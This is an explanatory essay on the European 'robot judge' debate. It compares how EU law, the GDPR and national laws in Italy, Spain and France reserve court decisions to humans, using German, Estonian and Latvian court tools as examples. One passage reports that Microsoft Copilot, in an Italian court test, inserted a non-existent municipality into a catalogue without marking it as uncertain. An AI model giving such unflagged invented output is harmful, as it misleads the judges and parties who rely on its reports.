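# Whether a human judge must keep the final decision when courts use AI, and the European debate over robot judges

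## What judging consists of and where a machine can enter it

Courts in several European countries use software that searches case law, sorts and summarises files, and drafts parts of judgments. In nearly all of them a human judge still makes the decision. Jurists, many of them in Germany, Italy and Spain, dispute whether the law requires this, whether it ought to, and whether a machine could decide cases at all. This is usually called the "robot judge" debate. A robot judge is a system that issues a binding court decision without a human having to approve it first. Decision support is machine output (research, a summary, a score, a draft) that a judge may use, change or reject.

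People in this debate often have different machines in mind. A program that orders an airline to pay and one that copies the airline's address into the court file are both called AI in the courts, but an objection to the first does not apply to the second. The part of the judge's work that the machine takes over also matters. The final decision-maker is the person or system whose act turns a proposed outcome into a binding judgment, and machines can do much of the work on a case before that act.

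### The steps of a judgment

If any kind of lawsuit suits a machine, it is probably a passenger's claim for compensation for a delayed flight. When a passenger lands in Munich three hours and forty minutes late and sues the airline, an EU regulation of 2004 fixes the sum by the distance of the flight, so the court doesn't have to put a value on her lost time. A paper of the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, cites a survey by the judges' association that counted 125,000 such claims in German courts in 2023, 80 per cent more than the year before, including about 37,300 at the local court in Cologne.

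The judge has to establish the facts, such as when the plane was due and when it arrived. The parties usually agree on those times. But if the airline blames a thunderstorm, the judge must find out how bad the weather was and whether it caused the delay, using weather reports, flight logs and perhaps a witness, whom the judge may or may not believe.

The judge then chooses and interprets the rule. In AG Erding's *Ausgleichszahlung wegen Flugverspätung* (2023), a ruling by the local court responsible for Munich airport, the passenger has a claim if she reaches her destination three hours or more after the planned time. This threshold comes from the courts' interpretation of Articles 5 to 7 of the regulation, rather than being written there. The airline's defence depends on a looser phrase, "extraordinary circumstances", and the Erding court accepts bad weather as such a circumstance only in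 a particularly severe, extreme form.

Applying the rule means deciding whether the facts fall under it. A pocket calculator could check that three hours and forty minutes is more than three hours, but it could not decide whether the storm was extreme. Basic Thinking (2020), a German business and technology site, reported a dispute over Ryanair flights cancelled during a pilots' strike in the summer of 2018. The regional court in Frankfurt had to decide whether the airline had done everything reasonable to prevent the cancellations, and after 17 months of litigation it held that the airline had not. Flight data alone cannot settle that question, because somebody has to decide what an airline can fairly be expected to do.

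The difficult question in an air passenger's claim sometimes has little to do with the flight. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025), passengers claimed €600 each after an insolvency plan had become a factor. The local court dismissed the claim, but the regional court awarded almost all of it.

Discretion is the freedom to choose among several outcomes, all of which the law permits. Our passenger's fixed sum leaves almost none, which largely explains why such claims attract automation. By contrast, the Federal Court of Justice in June 2023 allowed buyers of diesel cars with manipulated emissions damages of between 5 and 15 per cent of the purchase price, so someone has to choose a figure within that range (Spoenle, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal*).

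The judge also has a duty to give reasons, which means stating why the court decided as it did so that the parties and a higher court can check the decision. Finally, the judge issues the order, which German lawyers call the *Tenor*, either requiring the airline to pay a specified sum in euros plus interest or dismissing the claim. All the earlier steps are preparation for the order, which is the part a bailiff can enforce.

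Judges do not take these steps in a fixed sequence. A judge who already suspects that the storm was ordinary will read the weather report with that in mind, and many judges will have decided what to order before they start writing the reasons.

### Degrees of automation

A machine can enter at any of these steps, and it can take over more or less of each. Applied to the late passenger, the possibilities look roughly like this:

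| Degree | What the machine delivers | What makes the outcome binding |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical tool | Names, addresses and flight number, copied from the claim into the court's system | The judge's decision |
| Research and summary | Earlier rulings on storms; the two sides' arguments next to each other | The judge's decision |
| Draft or recommendation | The text of a judgment, or a suggestion that the claim should succeed | The judge's decision, after any changes to the draft |
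| Machine decision a judge must confirm | A finished ruling that waits for approval | The judge's approval |
| Machine decision open to appeal to a human | A ruling that stands unless a party challenges it | The machine's output |
| Machine decision with no human at all | A ruling that stands, with nobody to turn to | The machine's output |

Only the bottom two rows describe a robot judge. In the other rows, a human formally makes the final decision. But a judge who approves finished rulings by the hundred may be deciding very little, because of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough).

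Most of the tools German courts use are near the top of the table. The best inventory is *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte). At the local court in Cologne, a program that does not use AI checks whether incoming PDF files concern an air passenger claim, then transfers the parties' names and addresses into the case system so that clerks need not retype them. The local court at Königs Wusterhausen, near Berlin's airport, has KAI, a database of passenger-rights decisions with a chatbot. The Brandenburg Ministry of Justice put KAI's cost so far at around €140,000 and praised its structured comparison of the two sides' arguments. The regional courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück are testing a larger project, MAKI, which summarises the contents of files in mass litigation and sets them side by side.

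The table's rows are less separate than they look. Palmirani (2026), in *L'IA nella giustizia*, sorts court AI into help with documents, administrative tasks, the discovery of patterns, and support for decisions, but concedes that some applications do several of these jobs. She also thinks that administrative tools are increasingly affecting decisions, since magistrates so often have to fit their work to what the software allows. This seems right. In the passenger's case, a summary that leaves out the one line in which a witness says that other planes were landing normally changes the account of the facts that the judge receives.

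### How three kinds of system reach an output

The oldest kind works by coded rules. A programmer specifies, for example, that if the delay is at least 180 minutes and no extraordinary circumstance applies, the airline owes the sum for that distance. The same input always gives the same output. As the presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte put it, one can follow the path from facts to result with a finger along the branches of a decision tree. But people have to enter all the knowledge by hand, which is expensive and limits the range of uses. Somebody also has to judge whether an extraordinary circumstance applies and enter the answer, because the program does not make that judgment itself.

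Another approach is statistical prediction, in which developers give a program many past cases and it finds which features go with which outcomes. *The automaton-judge* (Ceresa Gastaldo, 2024) describes court software that links elements of earlier judgments to their operative part, then proposes the same solution for a new case with the same features. If most past claims that mentioned a July thunderstorm at Munich failed, the program will predict that a new one will fail too, without assessing whether the storm was extreme. It forecasts what courts would do, and its forecasts become outdated when the law changes. Before June 2023, German courts rejected claims from diesel buyers who could not show that the manufacturer had acted intentionally. A program trained on those rulings would have kept predicting defeat for buyers who had since gained a claim.

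A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces new text, such as a draft judgment, in response to a request. It builds the text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the request and of what it has written so far. Given the pleadings in the passenger's case, it will produce the facts, rule, application, reasons and order all at once, in good legal prose. The method does not guarantee that the model compared the delay with the three-hour limit, though a current model will usually get such a comparison right. Palmirani points out that the process is probabilistic, so the same question can get different answers at different times or after a small change of wording. This is awkward for a court, since two passengers on the same flight expect the same result.

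Real systems mix these methods. For example, a language model may extract the arrival time from a badly written claim and pass it to a coded rule, which does the arithmetic. The distinction still matters, partly because the EU AI Act does not cover purely rule-based programs, whatever they are used to decide.

The wish for a judge who works like a machine long predates computers. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that judges should be no more than the mouth that pronounces the words of the law, lifeless beings who can soften neither its force nor its rigour. Cesare Beccaria put the idea as a syllogism in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764): the general law is the major premise, the accused's act is the minor premise, and liberty or punishment follows. Both men feared the arbitrary power of judges. Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, was concerned with businessmen,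 who need to calculate how a court will rule just as they calculate their costs. Ceresa Gastaldo sees today's enthusiasm for AI judges as nostalgia for this programme, which legal theorists gave up once they accepted that reading a statute or weighing evidence always involves choices. She adds that prediction software would not fulfil it anyway. Such software learns from old rulings, so it follows precedent rather than the text of the law. Coded rules come much closer to what Montesquieu asked for, but somebody must still decide what the law's words mean before coding them.

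### Frauke and other drafting tools in Germany

Frauke, short for *Frankfurter Urteilskonfigurator elektronisch* ("Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator"), is the best-known European example of a machine that helps to write judgments. The local court in Frankfurt built it with IBM for the kind of claim our passenger brings.

According to IBM (2024), Frauke extracts the details of the case from the parties' written pleadings, then suggests suitable text blocks and fills them in with those details. The judge receives a document that needs only a few adjustments. The software chooses the text blocks based on both the case details and the Tenor, the part of the judgment that states the outcome. The judge therefore seems to have decided who wins before Frauke assembles the matching reasons. On that reading, the machine mostly takes over the typing, because the judge has settled whether the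 storm was extreme before drafting begins.

It also does not replace carefully written prose, because the court and the lawyers are exchanging templates. The Brandenburg ministry complains that specialised law firms file long pleadings in these cases that consist only of text blocks.

Frauke is also less active than its fame suggests. The presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte list it as a demonstrator developed in 2022 and give the project's status as completed. The most similar tool is a pilot at the local court in Erding, which extracts data from selected types of passenger claim and drafts a judgment. The entry on this pilot does not mention a judge deciding the outcome beforehand. If the tool chooses the outcome itself, it goes a real step further than Frauke, but the entry is too brief to tell.

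The higher regional court in Stuttgart has a drafting tool in daily use for appeals about diesel cars. In 2023 it had more than 13,000 of these appeals pending, some with pleadings of over 180 pages. The tool, OLGA, also built with IBM, searches the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply for facts such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. Judges chose which facts it looks for and how it groups the cases. They can click on each fact to see where in the file it comes from. If the file contains contradictions, the case goes back to a person to resolve them.

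OLGA has since moved some way down the table. Spoenle says that after the 2023 ruling on damages, the project team set out to connect it to a commercial database of used-car values. The program would use formulas set by the court to calculate whether the car's remaining value plus the benefit from the kilometres already driven exceeds the price the buyer paid, in which case there is no damage left to compensate. OLGA would flag such cases automatically and fill in a standard decision, and the court could then dispose of the appeal without an oral hearing. Spoenle insists that the judges decide in every proceeding, and formally they do, but a rejection with the figures already filled in is hard to distinguish from a machine decision that a judge must confirm. He reports that fewer than 5,000 of more than 28,000 appeals remained in the autumn of 2025. He gives the software part of the credit,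 though diesel litigation was also declining by then.

### Estonia's payment orders and the robot judge that was not there

On 25 March 2019, *Wired* ran a story about Estonia that people still cite. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) reported that the Estonian justice ministry had officially asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the system would handle disputes of less than €7,000 by analysing the documents and reaching a decision, which a dissatisfied party could appeal to a human judge. In the table above, this is a machine decision open to appeal to a human.

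On 16 February 2022, almost three years after the *Wired* story, a press officer called it misleading in the Estonian Ministry of Justice's statement *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and said that Estonia's public sector had never had "that kind of project or even an ambition". The denial had little effect on the literature. Ceresa Gastaldo's 2024 article, an updated translation of an Italian text from 2021, still cites the Estonian project as proof that robot judges are no longer science fiction. For *Digitalising Justice*, a study for the EU's fundamental rights agency, Susi and Susi (2025) interviewed 25 people from and around the Estonian justice system and found that AI there mostly did back-office work and that there were no plans to let it decide cases.

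Estonia does have a quick procedure for collecting undisputed debts, the payment order, which the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* describes. A creditor files electronically and briefly describes the claim and the supporting evidence, but need not attach the evidence. The debt, including interest and other extras, may not exceed €8,000. The ceiling used to be €6,400, according to the law firm note NJORD's *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure*, so the €7,000 in press reports matches neither figure. The court sends the debtor a proposal for payment. He can object without giving a reason within 15 days, or 30 if he received it abroad. An objection normally turns the matter into an ordinary lawsuit. If he neither pays nor objects, the court issues the order. After that he can appeal only on a few grounds, for example that the proposal reached him too late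 through no fault of his own or that the claim is clearly unfounded.

This procedure omits most of the steps of a judgment. Nobody hears evidence, exercises discretion or weighs an open term like "extraordinary circumstances", because the debtor's silence takes the place of these steps. That makes the procedure suitable for automation, and by 2022 it was largely automated. According to the ministry's statement, the system tracked the deadlines and generated and sent every document, with no signature needed. Court officials rather than judges ran it, and they still did some tasks by hand, such as checking debtors' addresses. They worked in a single department that handled about half of all civil cases.

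The ministry's denial was also narrower than it sounds. In the same statement, the ministry announced a plan to automate the payment order and suggested that the procedure could one day be autonomous. A system that issues payment orders without human approval is a robot judge in the strict sense, though a very modest one. The ministry was right that Estonia had no AI that would weigh two parties' arguments, but *Wired* was perhaps less wrong about whether a machine would make the final decision in small money claims.

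Latvia has since automated some debt rulings. In October 2025, Rieksta-Liepiņa of the Latvian justice ministry e-mailed the Estonian ministry (*Urgent*, 2025) for advice about orders that "would not be made by a judge or any other person". Her colleagues were worried about errors, including simple typing mistakes, and wanted to know whether Estonia had ever produced a faulty order. The Latvian parliament passed the law on 21 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Courts may now issue rulings in simple debt cases of up to €15,000 without a judge assessing each one, according to the Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026). Debtors have 30 days to object, up from 14, and the court can correct errors in an automated ruling on its own initiative or when a party asks. Latvian law already set out the criteria that judges applied in these cases, so coded rules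 can probably decide them without a language model.

All of this assumes that a debtor who does not object has no grounds to, and that assumption has caused problems in Estonia. Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders* reports that Estonian courts stopped taking consumer credit claims through the fast procedure. The procedure leaves no room to examine the merits, and judges had noticed that many of the loans that reached them broke the principles of responsible lending, even though the borrowers had not objected. Those claims now go to judges through ordinary proceedings. The Estonian Supreme Court, the Riigikohus (2026), counted 37,538 new civil cases in 2025, 7 per cent more than the year before, and attributed a considerable part of the rise to this change.

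## What European and national law reserves to the judge

In May 2026, the Latvian parliament allowed courts to issue simple debt rulings without a judge. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was then almost two years old and seems to rule this out. *Recital 61* (2024), in the Act's preamble, states that AI tools can support judges' power to decide but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This wording clearly supports opponents of robot judges, but its legal force is a separate question.

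### Recital 61 and the verb "assist"

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law, before the articles, in which the legislature explains why it adopted the rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998) it added that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the articles. *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) also ruled out using a recital to interpret the articles in a way clearly contrary to their wording. Recital 61 is therefore a good reason to choose the reading that keeps a human in charge where an article of the AI Act is ambiguous. But a passenger who lost a case decided by a machine cannot get the judgment set aside because of the recital alone. The word "must" in recital 61 is also rather odd, because under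 the EU institutions' own drafting guide, recitals should not contain normative provisions.

The recital relates to Article 6, under which an AI system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The Act places special duties on high-risk systems. *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), issued by Italy's judicial council, the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (CSM), sets out these duties for judges. They include risk management, good training data, technical documentation, traceability, accuracy and human oversight, which means that a person has the duty and the ability to check, correct or override the system's output. The provider must show that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market, and must register it in an EU database.

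Point 8(a) of the annex covers systems used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to help it research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. In our passenger's case, a program that reads the weather report and suggests that the storm was not extreme falls under point 8(a).

A program that blacks out a person's name before the court publishes a judgment is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because a recital excludes purely ancillary administrative work. Article 6(3) also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome. To qualify, a system must be meant for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a human has already finished, for detecting patterns in earlier decisions without replacing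 the human assessment, or for preparatory work.

The line between high-risk and other court software is thin. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, takes an example from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Under these, software that only transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but software that can also summarise the hearing or pick out the main arguments is. Galgani doubts that anyone can say in advance which tools affect a judge's independence of mind.

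All of these are tools for helping a judge. A robot judge fits point 8(a) badly, because the provision covers systems that "assist" a judge. D'Angiolella (2025), in *Giustizia e intelligenza artificiale tra l'AI ACT e il disegno di legge*, considers this wording decisive, arguing that the use of "assist" in both the recital and the annex shows that the legislature meant AI to remain a tool serving the court and excluded any system that replaces the judge.

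The weakness of this argument is that Annex III sorts systems by risk, so a use missing from the list normally faces fewer duties and is not necessarily forbidden. On a literal reading, a program that helps the judge to assess the storm would face the full set of duties, while a program that dismissed the claim by itself would face hardly any. Nobody can have wanted that result, and a court could avoid it by taking "judicial authority" to mean the institution instead of the individual judge. The program that dismissed the claim would then be assisting the local court in Erding with its caseload, and the strict duties would apply. But on that reading the Act regulates robot judges without prohibiting them. It does not authorise them either, since under recital 63 the high-risk label does not make a system lawful under other EU rules or national law.

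Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, and none of them concerns who issues a judgment. The one closest to the courts is predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but a person can oversee a system without approving each of its decisions.

Galgani finds no ban on AI in the courts in the Act, although she treats a human final decision as a condition of its use. D'Angiolella lists as one of the Act's gaps that it does not give priority to the reservation of humanity, the doctrine that only a human may take certain public decisions. This criticism is hard to reconcile with her argument from the word "assist", because the gap would matter much less if the verb already excluded replacing the judge.

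The AI Act probably contains no binding rule to match its strong statement of purpose. It is largely product law, dealing with how companies build, sell and use AI systems, and it leaves the organisation of courts to the member states. If Latvia's debt rulings come from coded rules, as seems likely, recital 61 does not apply to them, because the Act excludes such programs.

### The delay to December 2027

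The AI Act's high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III, including systems for courts, apply from 2 December 2027. Much of the commentary gives the date as 2 August 2026, which was correct until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Fernanda Iannone, a judge at the court of appeal in Naples, confirms the new date in *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato*.

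The delay happened because the harmonised technical standards that providers were supposed to follow to prove compliance were not ready. Until December 2027, a court that uses a language model to summarise pleadings therefore has no high-risk duties under EU law, but data-protection law and national procedural law still apply.

### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, would help our passenger more. Article 22 gives a person the right not to face a decision that comes solely from automated processing, such as profiling, if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A judgment dismissing her claim produces legal effects. European data-protection authorities read the article as a general prohibition, so she does not have to object in advance.

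Article 22 of the GDPR is binding and applies to both coded rules and language models. But the GDPR protects only natural persons, so the airline, as a company, cannot invoke the article. The article also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves open how much a judge must do before signing for a decision to fall outside it. The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA*, on credit scores, bears on that question.

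Article 22 also has three exceptions. One covers decisions necessary for a contract, which has little to do with courts. Another covers explicit consent, which both sides of a flight dispute might give in order to get a quick machine ruling. But according to the GDPR's preamble, people rarely consent freely when dealing with a public authority, so consent is a weak basis for automated rulings in a court system.

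The most important exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law includes suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. A parliament can therefore create a robot judge by statute without breaching Article 22, if the safeguards are good enough. In Latvia, the main safeguard would presumably be the 30-day period for objections. The test is stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, so a legislature would find it much easier to automate decisions on flight claims than on disability benefits.

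It is less clear what counts as a suitable measure. For contracts and consent, Article 22(3) requires at least the right to human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but it does not mention decisions authorised by national law. Recital 71 of the GDPR does list human intervention among the safeguards for all such decisions, so the clearest support for a human is again in a recital. This recital is more helpful, because "suitable measures" is an open term that a recital can help to interpret. A court would probably require some form of access to human intervention, but it is less certain that a human would have to act before the ruling took effect.

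The GDPR applies to courts, but Article 55(3) bars data-protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity, because outside supervision could threaten judicial independence. The passenger would therefore have to raise Article 22 before a court, most naturally on appeal. Article 23 also lets member states restrict this right by law to protect judicial independence and judicial proceedings, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights.

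Directive 2016/680, a separate law, applies to criminal matters. Member states had to write it into their own statutes. Article 11 requires them to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions. The authorising law must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, the body responsible for the processing.

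In this respect the criminal rule is firmer than the GDPR, because the article itself provides for human intervention. Automated fines would breach it if the accused had no human to turn to, but fines that stood unless the accused asked for a human could comply, at least with this directive. It is doubtful that an appeal to a different court would be enough, because the intervention has to come from the controller.

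### Italy: Article 15 of Law 132/2025

EU law leaves much to national parliaments, so the wording of their statutes matters. Italy has gone furthest in writing the human judge's role into a law on AI. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) took effect on 10 October 2025, and its Article 15 covers the courts in four paragraphs.

Whenever judicial work involves AI systems, paragraph 1 reserves to the *magistrato* every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. *Magistrato* covers public prosecutors as well as judges. The reservation is broader than recital 61, which concerns the final decision, something a judge could in theory take by approving a finished ruling. The Italian text requires the passenger's judge to decide what "extraordinary circumstances" means, whether the storm happened as the airline describes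 it, and whether to order payment.

Paragraph 2 puts the Ministry of Justice in charge of regulating the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and carrying out ancillary administrative tasks. Paragraph 3 is a transitional rule under which the ministry authorises any testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act applies in full, after consulting the two national AI authorities, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). By delaying the European duties, the Omnibus has therefore also prolonged the ministry's power of authorisation. Paragraph 4 requires the justice minister to promote AI training for magistrates and to provide it for administrative staff.

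Italian jurists disagree about how much paragraph 1 forbids. Some think it bars AI from the core of judging altogether. According to Galgani, Grimaldi reads it this way, as an absolute bar on AI in the most sensitive moments of the judge's work. D'Angiolella takes a similar view. She calls the paragraph a reservation of human jurisdiction and thinks paragraph 2 allows AI only for organisational and support work. On this view, a judge may use a program to schedule hearings but not to suggest how a statute applies to a case.

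Galgani considers the strict reading utopian. In her view, judges must remain accountable for their decisions but may use AI in reaching them. The drafting history supports this. The government's bill of May 2024 would have allowed AI "exclusively" for organising and simplifying judicial work and for researching case law and legal writing, but Parliament dropped that wording. She argues that the restriction would have driven judges to use AI anyway and hide it.

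Another argument for her reading is that Article 1 of the statute requires the law to be interpreted in conformity with the AI Act, and point 8(a) of that Act presupposes that courts will use AI to help interpret facts and law. If paragraph 1 barred such help, Italian courts could not use a whole class of systems for which the EU has written detailed quality rules. Both camps agree, however, that a system may not take the decision, so they disagree only about decision support.

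That ban has a gap that neither camp discusses. Article 2 of the law borrows the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which does not cover programs that run purely on coded rules. Read literally, paragraph 1 would not stop Italy from automating payment orders with a decision tree made of such rules. Other Italian law, starting with the Constitution, would still be an obstacle.

The ministry's role has also drawn objections. Iannone (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sull'IA*, asks whether a government department may decide which tools judges use, given the constitutional protection of judicial independence. The law gives the CSM no part in the authorisation, and AgID and ACN are government agencies under political direction. She also finds the categories in paragraph 2 blurred. Software that assigns cases to judges or sets their priority seems organisational but requires a legal assessment of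 each case. The paragraph also does not specify what kind of legal instrument the ministry must use. Galgani shares the concern about independence and contrasts Italy with Spain, where the judicial council itself approved an instruction on AI in January 2026.

### What the Italian judicial council allows

The CSM adopted its recommendations on 8 October 2025, two days before the law took effect. It told magistrates not to use unauthorised AI for judicial work in the strict sense. It also listed a dozen uses it considered acceptable within the justice system's own software, with human review. They include finding legal literature, summarising published decisions, preparing statistics and hearing calendars, checking language, and producing standard drafts in simple, repetitive matters for magistrates or their staff to adapt.

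According to the CSM, a program may help a judge to build a case-law search query or sort the results by topic. But a program that selects the "most relevant" rulings, suggests the prevailing interpretation or generates a template for the reasons already affects the judge's assessment, so the CSM put it outside the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. For example, software that shows the judge only the rulings in which a thunderstorm excused the airline could strongly influence the outcome of our passenger's case.

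This document was soon out of date. On 1 January 2026 the ministry began a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant built on language models, in the judicial offices. It then assured the CSM that the data would stay in Italy and that Microsoft would not use it to train models. On 22 July 2026 the CSM approved an update, the *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2026). The update describes the Omnibus as a provisional agreement; the regulation appeared in the Official Journal two days later.

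The update lets magistrates feed case documents into Copilot on a trial basis, as long as the work belongs to the "analytical and reconstructive" phase of a case and does not affect legal assessment. It adds five permitted uses:

- sorting procedural documents by type and function
- analysing the parties' pleadings in order to reconstruct their positions
- summarising case documents for classification and filing
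- comparing the parties' positions to identify what they dispute and what they must prove
- filling in standard forms such as European arrest warrants, which the magistrate must check and complete

To use AI in these ways, magistrates must work inside the ministry's own environment, have had training, and where possible use structured prompts that tie the answers to the case file. They must verify every output before using it. In automated workflows, the human check must be "blocking", meaning that the process cannot continue until someone has expressly approved the step.

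The CSM had reason to be careful. In one test, staff told Copilot to catalogue lists of real estate using only the documents supplied, but it inserted a municipality that does not exist, without marking it as uncertain. The council concluded that the standard version of Copilot is not adequate for the courts in the long term and asked for a system designed for legal work.

Under the update, magistrates still may not use AI to formulate the operative part of a decision or to draft judicial decisions, and they may not use generative systems that the ministry has not authorised. The drafting rule is stricter than German practice. A Stuttgart judge whose software flags a hopeless diesel appeal and fills in the standard rejection would probably break the rule in Italy. Frauke is a less clear case, because the Frankfurt judge apparently chose the outcome before the program assembled the text blocks,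 and the CSM still accepts AI support for serial work in simple matters.

The CSM said that courts could in future use AI for tasks closer to the decision, but only with systems certified under the AI Act. Italian law would still reserve the decision itself to the judge.

The CSM's recommendations do not have the force of a statute. Sanlorenzo (2026), in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*, describes them as guidance and caution. She points out that Italian law defines disciplinary offences by statute, so a magistrate who breaks an ethical rule does not automatically commit one. A judge who let Copilot write the operative part of a judgment would more likely be disciplined for breaching Article 15 than for ignoring the recommendations.

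### Spain: automated acts and assisted acts

In Spanish criminal matters, Article 14 of Organic Law 7/2021 implements the directive on criminal data. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have negative legal effects on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU law or a national provision with the rank of a statute expressly authorises them. The authorising provision must guarantee human intervention in any review of the decision. Such a provision could therefore allow a machine to decide, subject to human review. The law applies, alongside the rules of procedure, to personal data that criminal courts handle in their proceedings.

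Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 of 19 December 2023 contains the rules written specifically for court software. Article 56 defines an automated act as a procedural act that a suitably programmed system produces without human intervention in the individual case. It allows automation for procedural steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. Its examples are numbering pages, archiving cases, issuing copies and certificates, checking whether a lawyer has authority to represent a party, and declaring a decision final.

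Even so, the statute allows a machine to perform acts with legal effect without prior human approval. Declaring a decision final matters to the losing party, because it closes the ordinary route of appeal. Article 56 is limited to acts that require "no legal interpretation". If both sides agree that the plane was three hours and forty minutes late and the airline offers no excuse, one could argue that nothing needs interpreting. If the airline blames a storm, the case falls outside Article 56. The list of examples suggests that the government did not intend anything as ambitious as a judgment on the merits.

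Article 57 covers assisted acts, in which the system generates a full or partial draft that may support a judicial decision. The system may generate the draft only when the user wants it, and the user must be free to change all of it. The draft does not become a decision unless the judge, prosecutor or court clerk validates the final text, within their own powers and under their own responsibility.

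Spain reserves less to the judge than Italy does, but defines the final step more precisely. A Spanish judge may start from a complete machine draft, which Italy's CSM does not allow, but she must then adopt it as her own. Article 58 also requires the criteria for automated decisions to be public and objective. This requirement suits coded rules much better than a language model, whose developers cannot list its criteria.

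### France: a rule from 1978

The French rule is the oldest of the group, and it deals with a different danger. Article 2 of France's data-protection law of 6 January 1978 originally prohibited courts from basing a decision that assesses human conduct on automated processing that gives a profile of the person or his personality. Under the current version, in Article 47 of the same law, no court decision that involves an assessment of a person's conduct may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Article 95 repeats the rule for criminal matters.

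The French rule omits the word "solely", which makes it stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR on one point. Suppose a program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend because of his personality traits, and a judge relies on the rating to refuse bail. The judge's involvement may take the decision outside Article 22's prohibition, but the French rule still prohibits it because the score may not be a basis of the decision at all. How far a judge may still consider such a score among other material is open to interpretation, but the text limits decision support as well as robot judges.

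It is also narrower. A claim for €250 over a late flight involves assessing neither the passenger's conduct nor her personality, so this sentence would not stop a machine from deciding it. She would have to rely on the next part of Article 47, which prohibits decisions with legal effects based solely on automated processing of personal data. France kept the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. The GDPR also lets member states authorise other automated decisions, and Article 47 does this, under conditions, for individual administrative decisions but not for courts. A French robot judge for flight claims would therefore need a new statute, at least where a private person is a party and the system processes personal data.

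### Guidance from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. In December 2018, its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted a charter that gives guidance on AI in courts. The charter's five principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. Under the principle of user control, judges should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and should not be bound by that result when a particular case calls for a different one.

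The charter allows more automation than its reputation suggests. Under it, litigants should be told in clear language whether the solution an AI tool offers is binding, should keep their right to go to court, and should be able to object so that a court hears the case directly. This wording leaves room for a binding machine outcome only if litigants can still take the case to a human court. In setting this limit, CEPEJ had in mind the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

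In December 2025 CEPEJ added guidelines on generative AI for courts. As Iannone describes them in her article on case-law databases, a court should first identify the organisational problem it wants to solve, check whether simpler tools would do, and choose generative AI only if it expects a concrete and measurable benefit. It must also be able to suspend or correct the system if results fall short. A court with a large number of flight claims could well find that a decision tree and a set of text blocks are enough.

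Under the guidelines, human oversight also requires that judges have training, access to the sources, enough time to check the output and a real possibility of departing from it, so a signature at the end is not enough. Iannone classes both CEPEJ documents as soft law. They can influence how courts and legislators understand the binding rules, but a litigant cannot enforce them directly.

### The texts compared

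| Text | Does it bind? | What it reserves to a human | Does it exclude full automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 61 | No; it guides interpretation | The final decision | In its wording, yes, but it cannot do so alone |
| AI Act, Annex III point 8(a) | Yes; duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Nothing expressly; it makes systems that assist courts high-risk | No express exclusion; the meaning of "assist" is in dispute |
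| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a natural person, subject to exceptions | No; national law can authorise it with suitable safeguards |
| Directive 2016/680, Article 11 | Yes, on member states | A right to human intervention in criminal matters | No; it requires legal authorisation and access to a human |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 15(1) | Yes | Every decision on law, facts, evidence and the measure adopted | Yes for AI systems; its wording does not cover purely coded rules |
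| CSM recommendations and update | No; guidance for magistrates | The same decisions, plus the operative part and the drafting of decisions | Yes |
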